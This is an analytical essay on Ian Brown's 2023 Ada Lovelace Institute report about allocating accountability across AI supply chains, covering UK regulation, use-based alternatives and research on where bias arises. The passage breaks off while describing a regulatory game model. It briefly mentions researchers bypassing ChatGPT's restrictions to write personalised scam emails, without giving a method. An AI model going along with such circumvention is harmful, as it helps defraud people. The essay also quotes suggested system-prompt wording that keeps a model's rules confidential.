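# Allocating accountability in AI supply chains: the Ada Lovelace Institute's case

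## The report and the supply chains it describes

*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, by Ian Brown, is about who should be accountable for the risks of an AI system that several companies helped make. The Ada Lovelace Institute published the paper on 29 June 2023. The institute is an independent research body that the Nuffield Foundation set up in 2018 to make data and AI "work for people and society". Brown is a consultant on internet regulation and a visiting professor at the Fundação Getulio Vargas law school in Rio de Janeiro, and was previously a professor of information security at Oxford. He mainly argues that duties should fall on whichever company can best find and fix a given risk. For the large general models behind many products, that will often be the company that trained the model, but he argues that the organisations using those products should keep duties too.

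The PDF of Brown's paper is labelled "Expert explainer" and subtitled "a UK-centred regulatory perspective". Elliot Jones and Andrew Strait of the Institute contributed substantially. The work began with support from UKRI (the UK's public research funder), Edinburgh University's BRAID programme and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, where Brown had once been a scientific officer. UKRI set the initial hypotheses and the outputs it wanted; the findings do not represent the department's views. Brown conducted a rapid review of academic and grey literature, including preprints, using keyword searches and experts' reading suggestions, and did no primary research. Brown calls the example supply chains theoretical, since a real product or company usually belongs to several overlapping ones. The paper is therefore a guide to the arguments of early 2023, and it does not measure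 how companies divide the work or how often things go wrong.

In one of the report's examples, a company sells hospitals a tool that checks lung X-rays for signs of cancer. The tool also lets doctors dictate comments for the patient's report, using a voice-recognition model the company bought from another firm. The AI supply chain is the series of companies and other contributors whose data, code, models and services go into the finished tool. The voice-recognition firm is upstream, nearer to the making of a model, and the hospital is downstream, nearer to the patients. The hospital is also the deployer, the organisation that uses the finished system in its work. The toolmaker is an application developer, at least for the voice feature, because it builds a product on someone else's model.

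Brown is mainly concerned with foundation models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. A foundation model is one that its maker, the model developer, has trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. Brown treats "general-purpose AI" as a near-synonym.

### The gap in the UK's 2023 plan

Three months before Brown's paper came out, the UK Government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). The plan set out five principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress, and asked existing regulators to apply them within their own sectors. The government planned no new regulator and, at first, no new law. Its stated aim was to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself.

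In the hospital example, this arrangement works up to a point. The medicines regulator assesses the diagnostic tool for safety. The data protection, equality and care regulators can ask for model cards and datasheets, the standard documents that describe how a model or dataset was made and tested and what it is suitable for. But the organisation that has to satisfy these regulators may have bought the model from a supplier and know only what that supplier chose to write down. Brown argues that many companies and public bodies will need information from further up the chain just to meet their existing legal duties, and a way to report problems to the supplier who can fix them.

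The UK Government's plan said that legal responsibility should go to those "best able to identify, assess and mitigate AI risks effectively", which is very close to Brown's own position. The Government thought that too much liability for businesses that merely use AI could deter them from using it, and that holding foundation model developers too liable for what third parties do with their models would hamper innovation. It decided that it was too soon to change who is responsible for what. It also called specific action on large language models, the foundation models that produce text, premature, though it accepted that a defect in one could quickly reach every product adapted from it and that no single regulator's remit was likely to cover such a model directly. The disagreement with Brown is therefore narrower than the contrast between "regulate uses" and "regulate developers" suggests.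 Both wanted to assign responsibility to those most able to manage the risks, but the Government put off deciding what that meant for companies upstream.

Delay, though, may leave responsibility by default with the organisation using a tool if regulators cannot reach its developer. *Regulating AI in the UK*, a July 2023 briefing from the Ada Lovelace Institute that draws on Brown's paper, pointed out that many UK regulators are in practice equipped to examine a technology only when someone sells or uses it. The Institute also argued from national interest that, because Britain's strengths lie mostly in downstream products and services, British firms would tend to end up holding risks that others had created.

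### Seven ways to put a system together

How far a downstream company can protect itself depends on how it got the AI. Brown borrows a typology from Engler and Renda's *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a study for the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. Engler and Renda set out seven cases and tried to work out whom the draft EU law would hold responsible in each. Brown sorts the seven into three groups: systems built in-house, systems that rely on an API, and systems built or fine-tuned for a customer. An API is an interface through which a customer sends queries to a model that stays on the developer's servers. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset for a particular use.

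The table draws on both papers' descriptions. The examples are Engler and Renda's.

| Brown's group | Arrangement | Who can see inside the model | Who can change it | Who knows the use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-house | A company trains and runs its own system (allocating tasks in a warehouse) | The company | The company | The company |
| API | A developer sells access to a model it keeps (facial recognition) | Developer | Developer | Customer |
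| API | An integrator combines systems from several suppliers (exam monitoring) | Each supplier, for its own part | Suppliers for the parts, integrator for the whole | Integrator and its customers |
| For a customer | A contractor builds to order (fraud detection for a bank) | Client, perhaps with the contractor's help | Client | Client |
| For a customer | A vendor sells a product that keeps learning (a voice assistant) | Vendor | Vendor, though the customer's data also alters it | Customer, and the vendor in outline |
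| For a customer | A seller hands over a model and the buyer fine-tunes it (an insurance chatbot) | Both | Buyer | Buyer |
| For a customer | A vendor sells code and the customer supplies all the data (setting college tuition prices) | Neither fully | Neither fully | Customer, and the vendor in outline |

The simplest case is a system developed and used in-house, because one company can see the code, the data and how the system is used. Brown adds the condition that, after launch, the company keeps the staff who understand the system and does not outsource monitoring.

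When a model is supplied through an API, the developer has more control over it, but the customer knows more about how it is used. The customer can submit inputs and read outputs, but cannot inspect the model or correct its errors. The developer can do both, and can also write restrictions into the service or the contract, but may not know whether the answers are going into a marketing email or a decision about somebody's job. The developer could find out, but Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) reported in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that providers typically ran few checks, if any, on who their customers were or what they intended. Brown regards the supply chains of foundation models as similar, except that a single model feeds a great many uses at once.

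The integrator fits less well under the same heading. In Brown's description, the integrator may use the API only to sell its finished product, and Engler and Renda note that it may get the parts by contract or as fine-tuned models. Their example is software that monitors students during an exam, with separate models for video, audio and typing. The integrator chose the parts and knows what the product is for, but Brown doubts that it will always have the specialist knowledge to monitor what is inside those parts.

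Systems built or fine-tuned for a customer have little in common, except that the customer gets more than a connection to someone else's server. A bank that commissions a fraud detector gets full control of a system that it did not write and, in Engler and Renda's judgement, may not fully understand. The contractor can prohibit certain uses in the contract, but Brown expects that it may lack the means to enforce the prohibitions. A voice assistant is difficult for a different reason. The vendor keeps the model, but the model's behaviour changes with speech that only the customer provides. When the buyer receives the model itself, as with a general chatbot that the buyer retrains on insurance material, the buyer can test and alter it, and Engler and Renda find it more reasonable to place regulatory duties on the buyer.

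Any rule that assigns accountability to the best-placed company is hard to apply to the tuition software. The vendor writes a program that trains a model on whatever data a college enters. The data and the code together determine how the model behaves, but the vendor never sees the data and the college has only limited access to the code. Engler and Renda conclude that neither could fully evaluate or fix the system alone. Brown describes the same arrangement more hopefully, saying the deployer will have the staff to monitor the risks, but those staff would still have only limited access to the code.

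Engler and Renda listed several gaps in their typology. OpenAI had begun to let customers fine-tune a model through its API, an arrangement that falls between two of their types. They left out firms that collect and prepare data, because the draft law put no duties directly on them, and also firms that evaluate models for others. Brown adds that any of the seven types may include open-source components, which anyone may use and modify, and that a company that repairs or adapts such a component becomes hard to classify as developer or deployer. Brown also notes that an auditor, law firm or consultancy may have agreed by contract to manage some of the risks.

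More recent evidence suggests that "chain" is a simplification. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents dated between November 2022 and October 2026. They found about 9,700 organisations, many of them upstream of one partner and downstream of another. ByteDance, for instance, appears in the data as a user of OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. The search started from 36 large model providers and used public, mostly English-language sources, so the dataset covers those companies best and misses private deals. Cen and colleagues therefore do not claim that it is complete, but it supports Brown's warning about overlapping chains.

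### Ordinary features and distinctive ones

AI supply chains resemble those of other industries in many ways, and Brown gives the similarities as much space as the differences. Training large models takes a lot of capital and brings high returns to scale, as mining does, so few companies can do it. They need specialised data, computing power and people who know how to train a model, all of which are hard to come by. They also depend on other people's software. Brown quotes a 2018 security study by Qixue Xiao and colleagues, which found that Caffe, then a common framework for building AI models, relied on more than 130 libraries, and that another framework, TensorFlow, relied on 97 Python modules. A reported flaw in one of those modules could crash applications built on TensorFlow. Data protection and copyright law also continue to apply as material passes along the chain, much as they do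 when a business buys a marketing list or a stock photograph.

The comparison with physical goods also shows that a supply chain can fail even when there are supplier codes of conduct and audits. Both existed when Brazilian federal police found in 2021 that companies had been illegally extracting gold from the land of the Kayapó, an indigenous people, since 2015, and that some of it might have ended up in phones, tablets and games consoles. Brown compares documenting AI datasets to schemes for tracing minerals, and notes that companies need incentives to adopt such schemes.

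Brown describes several distinctive features of AI supply chains. The first is that models are new, complex and constantly changing, which makes them hard to standardise and makes it hard even to specify exactly what they do. They are also opaque, partly because suppliers prefer it that way. An Associated Press investigation found that an American maker of gunshot-detection systems had kept its internal data from defence lawyers, even in court. AI is also used widely, and a system can harm people who never dealt with any of the companies behind it, as when a flood of disinformation lowers the quality of public debate.

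The last is the "many hands" problem, in which so many people have contributed to an outcome that it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. This problem is older than modern AI. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) restates her points that companies produce software in settings where nobody is responsible for every decision, and that scattered groups of engineers write separate modules that often depend on code from elsewhere. Brown acknowledges that people also complained about opaque online supply chains before AI became widespread. In these respects, AI supply chains seem to differ from earlier ones in degree rather than kind.

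Cobbe and colleagues make a better case that something has changed. They treat accountability as an arrangement in which an actor must explain itself to a body that can impose consequences, such as a regulator. Most proposals for AI accountability focus on what happens inside one organisation. A software company used to take in components and ship a product that it then controlled. Now it often rents components as services, and each supplier keeps running its own part after the product is in use. Even a home thermostat may rely on a weather service that relies on thermometers owned by others. These organisations may not have decided to work together, and may know little about anyone more than a step or two away in the chain.

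According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), suppliers still withhold what they know about risks, most likely for commercial reasons, and some don't know they have created a risk. In other cases the risk comes from the way several suppliers' technologies interact and appears only once the deployer is using the system, so no supplier could have found it by testing its own part.

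## The argument for dividing duties along the chain

Brown gives regulators four principles for deciding who in a supply chain should do what: transparency, incentivisation, efficacy, and accountability through contracts. Brown describes them as an initial framework to build on and illustrates each with one of Engler and Renda's seven arrangements, though all four principles are relevant to every arrangement.

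### Four principles

Transparency concerns what each company can tell the others so that someone can find and address risks. In Brown's scenario, a developer sells a complete system to a company that trains it further on its own data and then uses it. The extra training may explain some of the system's behaviour, but to judge the rest, the buyer has to know how the developer trained and tested the model, and on what data. Good documentation may therefore let the buyer take on more responsibility.

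Information also has to travel back up the chain. Brown cites a suggestion by Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford that downstream users should file public fault reports, as programmers do for software bugs, and that developers should notify every user when they change or withdraw a model. That is hard to do if people have downloaded the model without telling the developer. Brown also cites research in favour of keeping dated copies of a system, so that investigators can examine the version that caused a harm. But companies may ignore the information they receive, so regulators also need to use rewards and penalties.

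Incentivisation is about who has the most reason to deal with a risk, and how a regulator could strengthen that reason while keeping down the overall cost of fixing problems. In the scenario where a vendor sells code and the customer trains a model with it, Brown suggests that a regulator could make the customer ensure that both companies have assessed the risks. Alternatively, it could put the duty on the vendor, which would then sell only to customers who agreed to carry out assessments. The regulator would need legal powers for either option, and the vendor may well be outside the UK.

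The worry is that when several companies could act, each leaves it to the others. Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* and found that they generally accepted that AI could do harm but thought dealing with it was someone else's job. One had built translation demos from existing open-source parts. He didn't take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because it was a shared project, and he thought the final responsibility lay with whichever client deployed the service. Widder and Nafus recruited partly through their own contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of how engineers come to think this way than of how many do.

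Brown takes a special sense of "value chain" from this study, whereas Engler and Renda use the term simply to mean the supply chain. For Brown, treating a supply chain as a value chain means asking what each company can add, and what rewards or penalties would get it to address harms. Widder and Nafus were more concerned with working relationships. They give the example of the model card, which a developer normally writes once and passes on. They would have other companies add to it, for instance when a deployment reveals a bias that the developer had not recorded.

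That would be difficult, since the engineers in the study tended to regard model cards as paperwork for internal approval, and one team had given the work to a contractor. Widder and Nafus suggest backing the cards with contract terms, and having customers routinely ask suppliers whether people consented to the use of their data and whether the workers who labelled it received a decent wage. Brown adopts both suggestions. Widder and Nafus also discuss abandoning general-purpose components and building software directly with the people it will affect, but Brown does not pursue this, and it would be little help to a regulator dealing with GPT-4.

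Assigning duties by efficacy means considering who can most easily find a risk and who can do most about it, which may be several companies together. In Brown's scenario, a customer accesses a model through an API. Because the developer keeps control of the model and can monitor its use, a regulator with the necessary powers could make the developer mainly responsible.

The last principle concerns what companies can settle by contract. When a contractor builds a system to order, it can agree to supply documentation and fix reported errors, while the client agrees to watch for them. Brown expects the company that sells an AI product to bear legal liability at first, then consider whether its suppliers should pay some of the cost. The seller therefore needs contracts that secure information and repairs all the way up the chain. But upstream suppliers are often larger, and a small customer may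 have to accept their standard terms, as many do with cloud services. Those terms could increase the customer's liability under data protection law. Brown suggests that regulators issue guidance on such contracts, as Japan's government has done.

### The Buick case

Brown's precedent for the efficacy principle is *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (Cardozo, 1916). Donald MacPherson was thrown from his Buick when a wheel collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer, and a reasonable inspection could have revealed the defective wood. Buick argued that it owed a duty of care only to the dealer who had bought the car from it. Cardozo rejected this for the New York Court of Appeals. He held that if a product is dangerous when badly made, and its manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without further tests, the manufacturer owes those people a duty of care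 whatever its contracts say. Buick could not skip "ordinary and simple tests" just because its supplier was reputable.

Brown attributes the ruling to the fact that neither the consumer nor the dealer had any real insight into, or control over, how the car was made. *Cybersecurity’s Third Rail* (Dempsey, 2023), an article on software liability, is the source of this explanation and summarises Tom Wheeler and David Simpson's reading of the case. Cardozo himself relied on the foreseeable danger and on Buick's position as maker of the finished product. This makes the case an awkward precedent for duties upstream. Buick assembled the car from other companies' parts, so its nearest counterpart is the application developer, and Cardozo expressly left open whether the maker of a part could be held liable.

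*Smith v. Peerless Glass Co* (Crouch, 1932), a later case that Brown does not mention, fits better. A soda bottle had exploded and blinded a woman in one eye. The same court now held that makers of components owe a duty of care as well as assemblers, and that neither can escape it by pointing to tests the other would probably run. The glassmaker had left out a customary hot-and-cold-water test for flaws in the glass, and there was no evidence that bottlers ever used that test or that this bottler knew about that kind of flaw. Together the two cases support Brown's general position quite well, since each company has to run the tests reasonably expected of its trade. Both, however, are about compensation for physical injury rather than duties that a regulator sets in advance.

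### Why foundation models shift duties upstream

Brown's argument about foundation models can be set out like this:

1. A flaw in a foundation model can spread to every product that companies build on it.
2. Often only the model developer has the access needed to find and correct the flaw.
3. Many downstream companies are small and lack the means to deal with it.
4. Duties should go to whoever can carry them out most effectively.
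5. So some duties, such as checking the quality of training data and evaluating the model for bias, belong with the model developer.

Much of this argument comes from an open letter to Members of the European Parliament, *Call for better protections of people affected at the source*. Ten organisations signed it on 25 October 2022, including Access Now, European Digital Rights and the Future of Life Institute. They argued that only a handful of companies made general-purpose systems, all with huge computing resources and the world's best researchers. Several hundred applications might depend on one such system, and "any failure present in the foundation will be present in the downstream uses". The organisations using those applications generally had no control over the model. Even if they did, they would probably be unable to make sense of so much data and would not know why the developer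 had designed the model as it did. The signatories wanted developers to meet all the draft AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data governance, documentation and testing.

Brown is slightly more careful, writing that an error by the developer "could" cascade to everyone downstream. Neither Brown nor the signatories give data on how often this happens. The signatories' examples, such as extremist content and anti-Muslim bias, show that general models can have faults, but not that those faults persist in products adapted from them.

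Brown adds two economic reasons. When many companies use the same model, fixing a problem once at the source may be cheaper than having each of them work around it. And if the law exempts general models, as Engler and Renda warned, developers may design and sell them in ways that leave the regulatory duties to their customers. Brown also quotes the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who objects that this would excuse the companies best placed to reduce the risks while burdening smaller ones with duties they can't afford to fulfil.

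The developer is still not responsible for everything. The more uses a model has, the harder it is for its developer to foresee them all, and even working closely with a customer may not help for long. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees had built a system with a customer at the customer's site, but could not find out what the customer did with it after the prototype stage. *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* therefore left deployers with human oversight, logging and extra testing for their particular use, especially when the developer could not reasonably have foreseen that use. Brown agrees that some duties must stay with deployers, and expects developers' controls on misuse to work about as well as content moderation, where even the best systems stop only some of the banned material.

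*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a 2026 paper from Queen Mary University of London that Microsoft funded, proposes a similar division of responsibility but starts with the regulated organisation that uses the AI, which would remain primarily responsible. Developers and integrators would share responsibility according to what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

### A biased shortlist

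Brown applies the argument to recruitment. A developer builds a foundation model from proprietary, public and scraped data. A recruitment software company fine-tunes the model through an API on its clients' data and offers the result as an online service. Employers and agencies then use the service to help them decide about job applicants. The four principles suggest what should happen if, say, an employer finds that the service keeps ranking women below men with similar experience, though Brown does not trace a fault through this chain.

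The employer is well placed to notice bias because it has the applications and the rankings, though with only a few vacancies it may be unable to tell bias from chance. The software company may be able to compare results across its clients. The model developer can test the underlying model but may never see a hiring decision. So the employer needs to report the problem to the software company, which has to work out where the bias comes from. If the bias towards men came from the clients' data, the software company can change that data and fine-tune the model again. If it was already in the foundation model, the software company may be able to reduce it, but only the developer can correct the foundation model itself, and the developer should then alert its other customers. In the meantime, the employer can stop using the rankings.

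The employer may also have to answer to two regulators. The Equality and Human Rights Commission deals with discrimination, and employers must take its code of practice on employment into account. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, can ask whether the service used applicants' personal data fairly. In Brown's example, the model developer keeps the fine-tuned model's datasheet and model card up to date, and the software company and employers can show them to either regulator. This is slightly odd, since the software company supplied the fine-tuning data and probably knows more about it. A model card also can't show how a particular employer used the rankings. Brown argues that the developer should have to evaluate the foundation model for bias because nobody else has the access to do so, and that the software company should have a similar duty for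 its own version.

Neither regulator specialises in recruitment, and Brown thinks companies are more likely to respect equality duties in a sector with its own regulator, such as finance. However, the ICO (2024) has since audited several developers and providers of AI recruitment tools, one step up the chain from employers. It made almost 300 recommendations, all of which the companies accepted at least in part. It also published questions for employers to ask suppliers before buying a tool, much as Widder and Nafus had proposed. But the companies had consented to the audits, which did not cover generative AI, according to Inside Global Tech's *ICO Audit on AI Recruitment Tools* (2024). The audits are therefore little evidence of whether a UK regulator could get a foundation model developer to fix anything.

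### Release and open source

How much a developer can do about a fault also depends on how it released the model. Brown uses a scale devised by the researcher Irene Solaiman, which runs from keeping the model in-house to publishing everything under an open-source licence. The steps in between are, in order, access for outside researchers, gradual release of more capable versions, public use of a model on the developer's servers, and downloads. Brown argues that the more control a developer keeps over a model's design and use, the more responsibility it should bear.

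A developer that hosts its own model can filter the answers and limit how much anyone uses it. These controls are imperfect: Brown cites researchers who got around ChatGPT's restrictions to produce personalised scam emails. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can do little more than forbid certain uses in the licence. But companies that use open components can take on duties that an API customer can't. Brown's example is a bank that uses open-source training software and its own customer data to build a model for approving mortgages. The bank can test and update the model itself, and it answers to the financial and data protection regulators for its use of the model.

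*Call for better protections of people affected at the source* opposed this sliding scale and asked for developers to have the same duties however they made their systems available. That position has some merit. If a developer's responsibility shrinks as its control does, it could shed duties by publishing its model, even though it chose the training data and nobody downstream can change that choice. Brown does not discuss this possibility directly, but does say that regulation must address how companies release AI.

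Brown is nonetheless skeptical of restrictions on open-source publication. He expects that without a comprehensive international agreement, which seemed hard to imagine in 2023, people would keep developing and sharing models in other countries, including the United States, where the constitution strictly limits the government's power to stop publication. The techniques and data are also already circulating. One pharmaceutical company used a public database and software based on open-source tools to generate 40,000 highly toxic molecules in under six hours, although other scientists doubted that this would translate easily into weapons. Restrictions would also slow research, including research on finding and fixing harms, especially outside the largest companies.

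Brown compares this to the failed attempts by the United States and its allies to control the spread of encryption in the 1980s and 1990s. Brown admits that the analogy is imprecise, because large models take far more resources to create than encryption software does. Governments might therefore be able to control the most capable models through the few companies able to train them, though Brown leaves open whether that would be feasible.

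### What the principles leave undecided

Brown mainly wants government to make AI companies disclose more about their models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 and Google released its chatbot Bard, both refused to give details of the models' architecture and data sources, citing competition and safety. Brown thinks this should alarm regulators, because it prevents customers and auditors from assessing the models. Brown argues that governments and regulators should standardise documents such as model cards and datasheets, ideally through international standards, and that the law should require them from any company that puts AI models or services on the UK market.

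This request is fairly modest, given that the argument was about who should repair what. Disclosure would help the recruitment company locate a bias, but it would not oblige the model developer to remove it. Brown accepts that transparency is not sufficient, and wants regulators to assess risks and assign responsibilities beforehand as well as police uses afterwards. But the paper still lists, as a further question, how to apply specific responsibilities to foundation model supply chains.

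The principles can also conflict. Disclosure can threaten trade secrets, and opening up a model for inspection weakens the developer's control over its use. A contract may leave a small company with a duty that its supplier could perform better. Brown recognises these tensions but gives no rule for weighing them. If the biased recruitment model came from an American developer, Brown's framework would allow a UK regulator to respond in either of two ways. It could try to make the developer fix the model, on grounds of efficacy. Or, on grounds of incentives, it could fine the British employer, which is within its reach, and hope that enough customers complain to the supplier.

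## The case for regulating uses instead, and the evidence

Engler and Renda, whose typology Brown borrowed, disagreed with Brown about who should carry the duties. They thought most of the duties should stay with the company that puts a model to a particular use. Engler (2022) put the case more bluntly that November in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, and France, Germany and Italy argued along similar lines in a joint paper a year later.

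### Risk depends on the use

Engler's examples of what a single language model might do include searching legal documents, writing advertising copy, grading essays and detecting toxic comments. The same error could be trivial in one of these uses and serious in another. A developer can improve the model, but can't guarantee that it will be accurate and fair in every product built on it. Testing the model also can't settle whether anyone should build a particular product. Even if a developer removed every measurable bias from the model behind Brown's recruitment service, an employer might still be wrong to let software rank its applicants.

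The legal version of this argument is that the draft EU law classed systems as high-risk largely by their intended purpose, and a general model has no particular purpose. A regulator could ask the developer to assess every foreseeable use, but Engler and Renda thought this might be impossible even for a responsible, well-funded company. DeepMind had trained one model, Gato, on 604 distinct tasks. Engler and Renda also worried that a company using an approved model might treat that approval as evidence that its own product complied, and they wanted the law to warn against this.

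A rule attached to the model also burdens people who are doing nothing risky, because it applies even if the model's only use is, in Engler's example, recommending clothes. Engler and Renda feared that researchers unsure whether the law covered their models would stop publishing them, and that the public would then lose a way to scrutinise widely used methods. They proposed exempting anyone who published a complete model under an open-source licence, but whoever deployed it for a regulated purpose would still have to meet all the requirements.

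Engler and Renda wanted to put responsibility on the "cheapest cost avoider", the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's term for whoever can most effectively identify a risk and act to reduce it. This is nearly the same as Brown's efficacy principle. But they point out that a risk may be easiest to detect at one company while another is best placed to act on it. So the disagreement is mostly about facts, particularly how much a downstream company can find out and fix.

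### Handing over the model

Engler and Renda proposed a voluntary code of conduct under which developers of general-purpose models would explain how to use their models responsibly, as far as they could be expected to know. They also suggested requiring developers to state which uses they had envisaged, and perhaps which they considered unsafe. For high-risk products built on an API, one of their options was to make the developer collaborate with the downstream company before and after launch.

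Their other recommendations mostly concerned the rest of the chain. They wanted the law to discourage high-risk versions of the tuition-software arrangement, in which nobody can see the whole system, and to define more clearly who counts as the provider in each type of chain. They also wanted organisations using high-risk systems to be required to tell the people affected and to have trained staff oversee the system. The following month, the Future of Life Institute, which funded the study, signed the open letter for stronger duties on developers.

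Engler's own, more radical alternative was to require developers who want to sell models for hiring, medicine, education, finance or any other high-risk use to hand over the model itself, with documentation of the data and training. API customers can't inspect the model, and extensive testing is expensive because they pay by the amount of data they send. Under Engler's proposal, the buyer could test the model indefinitely inside the finished product and take full responsibility for the results. The regulator would have one company to deal with. Lawmakers wouldn't need to define general-purpose AI, since the rule would apply to any pre-trained model in a high-risk product.

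Developers would probably resist, as Engler expected, because they earn money by charging for access and want to protect their intellectual property. Even companies given access to a model might be unable to audit it, since some models need massive hardware, as Engler and Renda themselves note. A small recruitment software company, for example, might receive a model that it couldn't afford to run. Engler also concedes that the proposal does nothing about people who use models for deepfakes, harassment or disinformation, and probably makes those harms slightly worse by spreading the models further. He would leave them mainly to other measures, such as content moderation by online platforms.

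The proposal is unusual for use-based regulation because it starts by placing a heavy obligation on the developer. It then removes the developer's responsibility for what happens next.

### What downstream companies can fix

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) provide the best evidence for Engler's side in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019, for two tasks. One was to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The other was to flag toxic comments among just under 130,000 from Wikipedia discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they ran a debiasing algorithm on the model, added random noise to it, or replaced it with a copy that had never been trained.

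These changes mostly didn't make a large difference to bias in the finished classifiers, as they should have if that bias came mainly from the original model. After debiasing, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon correctly when the biography had used "he" as when it had used "she". Even the untrained copy, once fine-tuned on the biographies, showed much the same pattern of bias across occupations as the ordinary model. The correlation between the two patterns was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match.

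The fine-tuning data explained much more of the classifier's bias than the original model did. In a regression, a 10% increase in the prevalence of "she" biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the classifier's success rate on those biographies relative to the "he" ones. A reduction in the original model's bias as large as debiasing achieved for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%. The original model mattered more in the toxicity task, but still less than the fine-tuning data.

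This suggests that the recruitment software company should examine its own data before blaming the developer. But Steed and colleagues also tried the obvious repairs to the data, and these didn't work well either. Balancing the "he" and "she" biographies within each occupation left the pattern of bias almost unchanged. Deleting the names of identity groups from the toxicity data seemed to reduce bias only in a model that had not been pre-trained. The pre-trained model had apparently learned its associations elsewhere, and classified the single word "gay" as toxic. A year earlier, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin and Barbieri, 2021) gave more support to upstream repairs. It found that a round of fine-tuning designed to reduce bias could still help after later fine-tuning for another task.

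RoBERTa is a small, old model, and many companies now adapt models by writing instructions instead of retraining them. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple studied this kind of adaptation in *Bias after Prompting* (2025), using four open models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families. Their main test had 3,160 sentences, each with two occupations and a pronoun, and the model had to decide which occupation the pronoun referred to. They measured how much more often it chose each occupation when the pronoun was male. They did this first using the model's raw word predictions, then after prompting it with the task, with or without worked examples.

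The two sets of biases matched closely, with correlations of at least 0.94 for gender in every model. In a separate question-answering test, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age but fell as low as 0.42 for nationality. The earlier fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions also made little difference to the pattern, reducing Mistral's average gender bias from 41% to 34% and Falcon's from 31% to 29%.

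High correlations show only that a model favours men for the same occupations before and after prompting, not that it does so as strongly. The largest Llama model's average bias fell from 22% to 10% with an ordinary prompt, while its correlation was still 0.94. It would be surprising if the pattern disappeared, since a prompt doesn't change the model itself. Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about causation.

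Their tests of debiasing prompts are more useful for deciding who should be responsible for what. With the smaller Llama model, one method cut average bias from about 27% to under 6%, with some loss of accuracy. The same method hardly changed the pattern of bias in Mistral or Falcon. Two methods that asked the smaller Llama model to reconsider its own answers made the bias slightly worse. A downstream company can therefore sometimes reduce bias a great deal with a prompt, but it has to test the prompt on its own model.

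Companies can also add bias through system prompts, the standing instructions that take priority over whatever a user types. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested six commercial models with 50 descriptions of demographic groups, such as religions and disabilities. The researchers mentioned the user's group in either the system prompt or the user's message, then asked the model to describe people or to rank them in 40 scenarios about allocating resources. All six models produced more biased descriptions when the information was in the system prompt, and the difference was greater in larger models. This placement could also shift the rankings further from those the model gave without the information. An application developer writes the system prompt, so testing the model without it would not reveal the problem.

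Some upstream decisions may nonetheless be impossible to undo downstream. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) use the term "dispersed control" for cases where a supplier changes its model and the next company can't restore the previous behaviour by changing its own part. In a case study combining theory and experiments, they found that making an upstream model satisfy certain definitions of fairness changed the trade-off between fairness and performance downstream, even when the downstream company used a different definition. Customers therefore have to work with the developer's choices about fairness, though this doesn't mean that upstream fairness work is harmful.

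The evidence on repairs favours Brown where customers can only write prompts, and Engler where they can retrain a model on plenty of their own data. It gives little support to the idea that fixing the foundation model will fix the products, or to leaving everything to the application developer, who may find that the obvious repairs don't work.

### How far information travels

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what one company can see of the chain it belongs to. The horizon moves because companies keep changing their suppliers and the data that passes between them.

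System prompts are an example. The model developer may write one set of instructions and the application developer another, and Neumann and colleagues point out that each company typically sees only its own. Users see neither set. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service suggested wording that tells a model to refuse to reveal its rules because they are "confidential and permanent". If the recruitment service produces a biased shortlist, perhaps nobody will have a complete list of the instructions that led to it.

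Hopkins and colleagues treat the horizon as a number of steps in a network, beyond which a company can't see how the parts connect. For example, a company might buy a model and fine-tune it on another supplier's dataset, not knowing that the developer had already trained the model on some of the same material. The finished system may be overconfident about that material, and the company won't know to check for this. Hopkins and colleagues also found that explanations, which a law might require for automated decisions, became less faithful as a chain grew longer or wider. In one of their illustrative chains, a hiring tool depends on a model that judges candidates, which depends on software that extracts text, which depends on software that reads scanned pages.

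Widder and Nafus's interviews suggest that working habits add to this ignorance. Better documents would not help much if engineers kept treating them as internal paperwork.

Outsiders have an even harder time. In 2026 Cen and colleagues had to search month by month through news stories, press releases and company blogs to establish who supplies whom. More than half of the organisations they found appeared in fewer than three entries, and companies tend to play down risks in press releases. The study doesn't cover what companies disclose to each other under contract, which may be much more than they publish. But a regulator starting from public information could easily miss the supplier whose model caused a problem.

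The evidence on information therefore favours Brown's call for compulsory disclosure. It counts against a purely use-based approach, in which the law requires nothing of developers and leaves their customers to find everything out. It is weaker evidence against Engler's proposal, which also depends on making developers disclose what they know.

### When a weak rule makes products less safe

Even if a downstream company can fix a flaw, making it do so may change what the developer bothers to fix. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a game between two companies. A generalist makes a model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular field. In the simplest version the only thing that matters about the product is its safety, which is a single number, and a safer product earns more. The game goes as follows:

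1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist's model, the specialist's product or both.
2. The companies agree how to divide the revenue. The generalist will get a share δ and the specialist the rest.
3. The generalist brings the model to safety level β₀, at a cost of c₀β₀².
4. The specialist raises the level to β₁, at a cost of c₁(β₁ − β₀)². Either company can refuse to take part, in which case neither earns anything.

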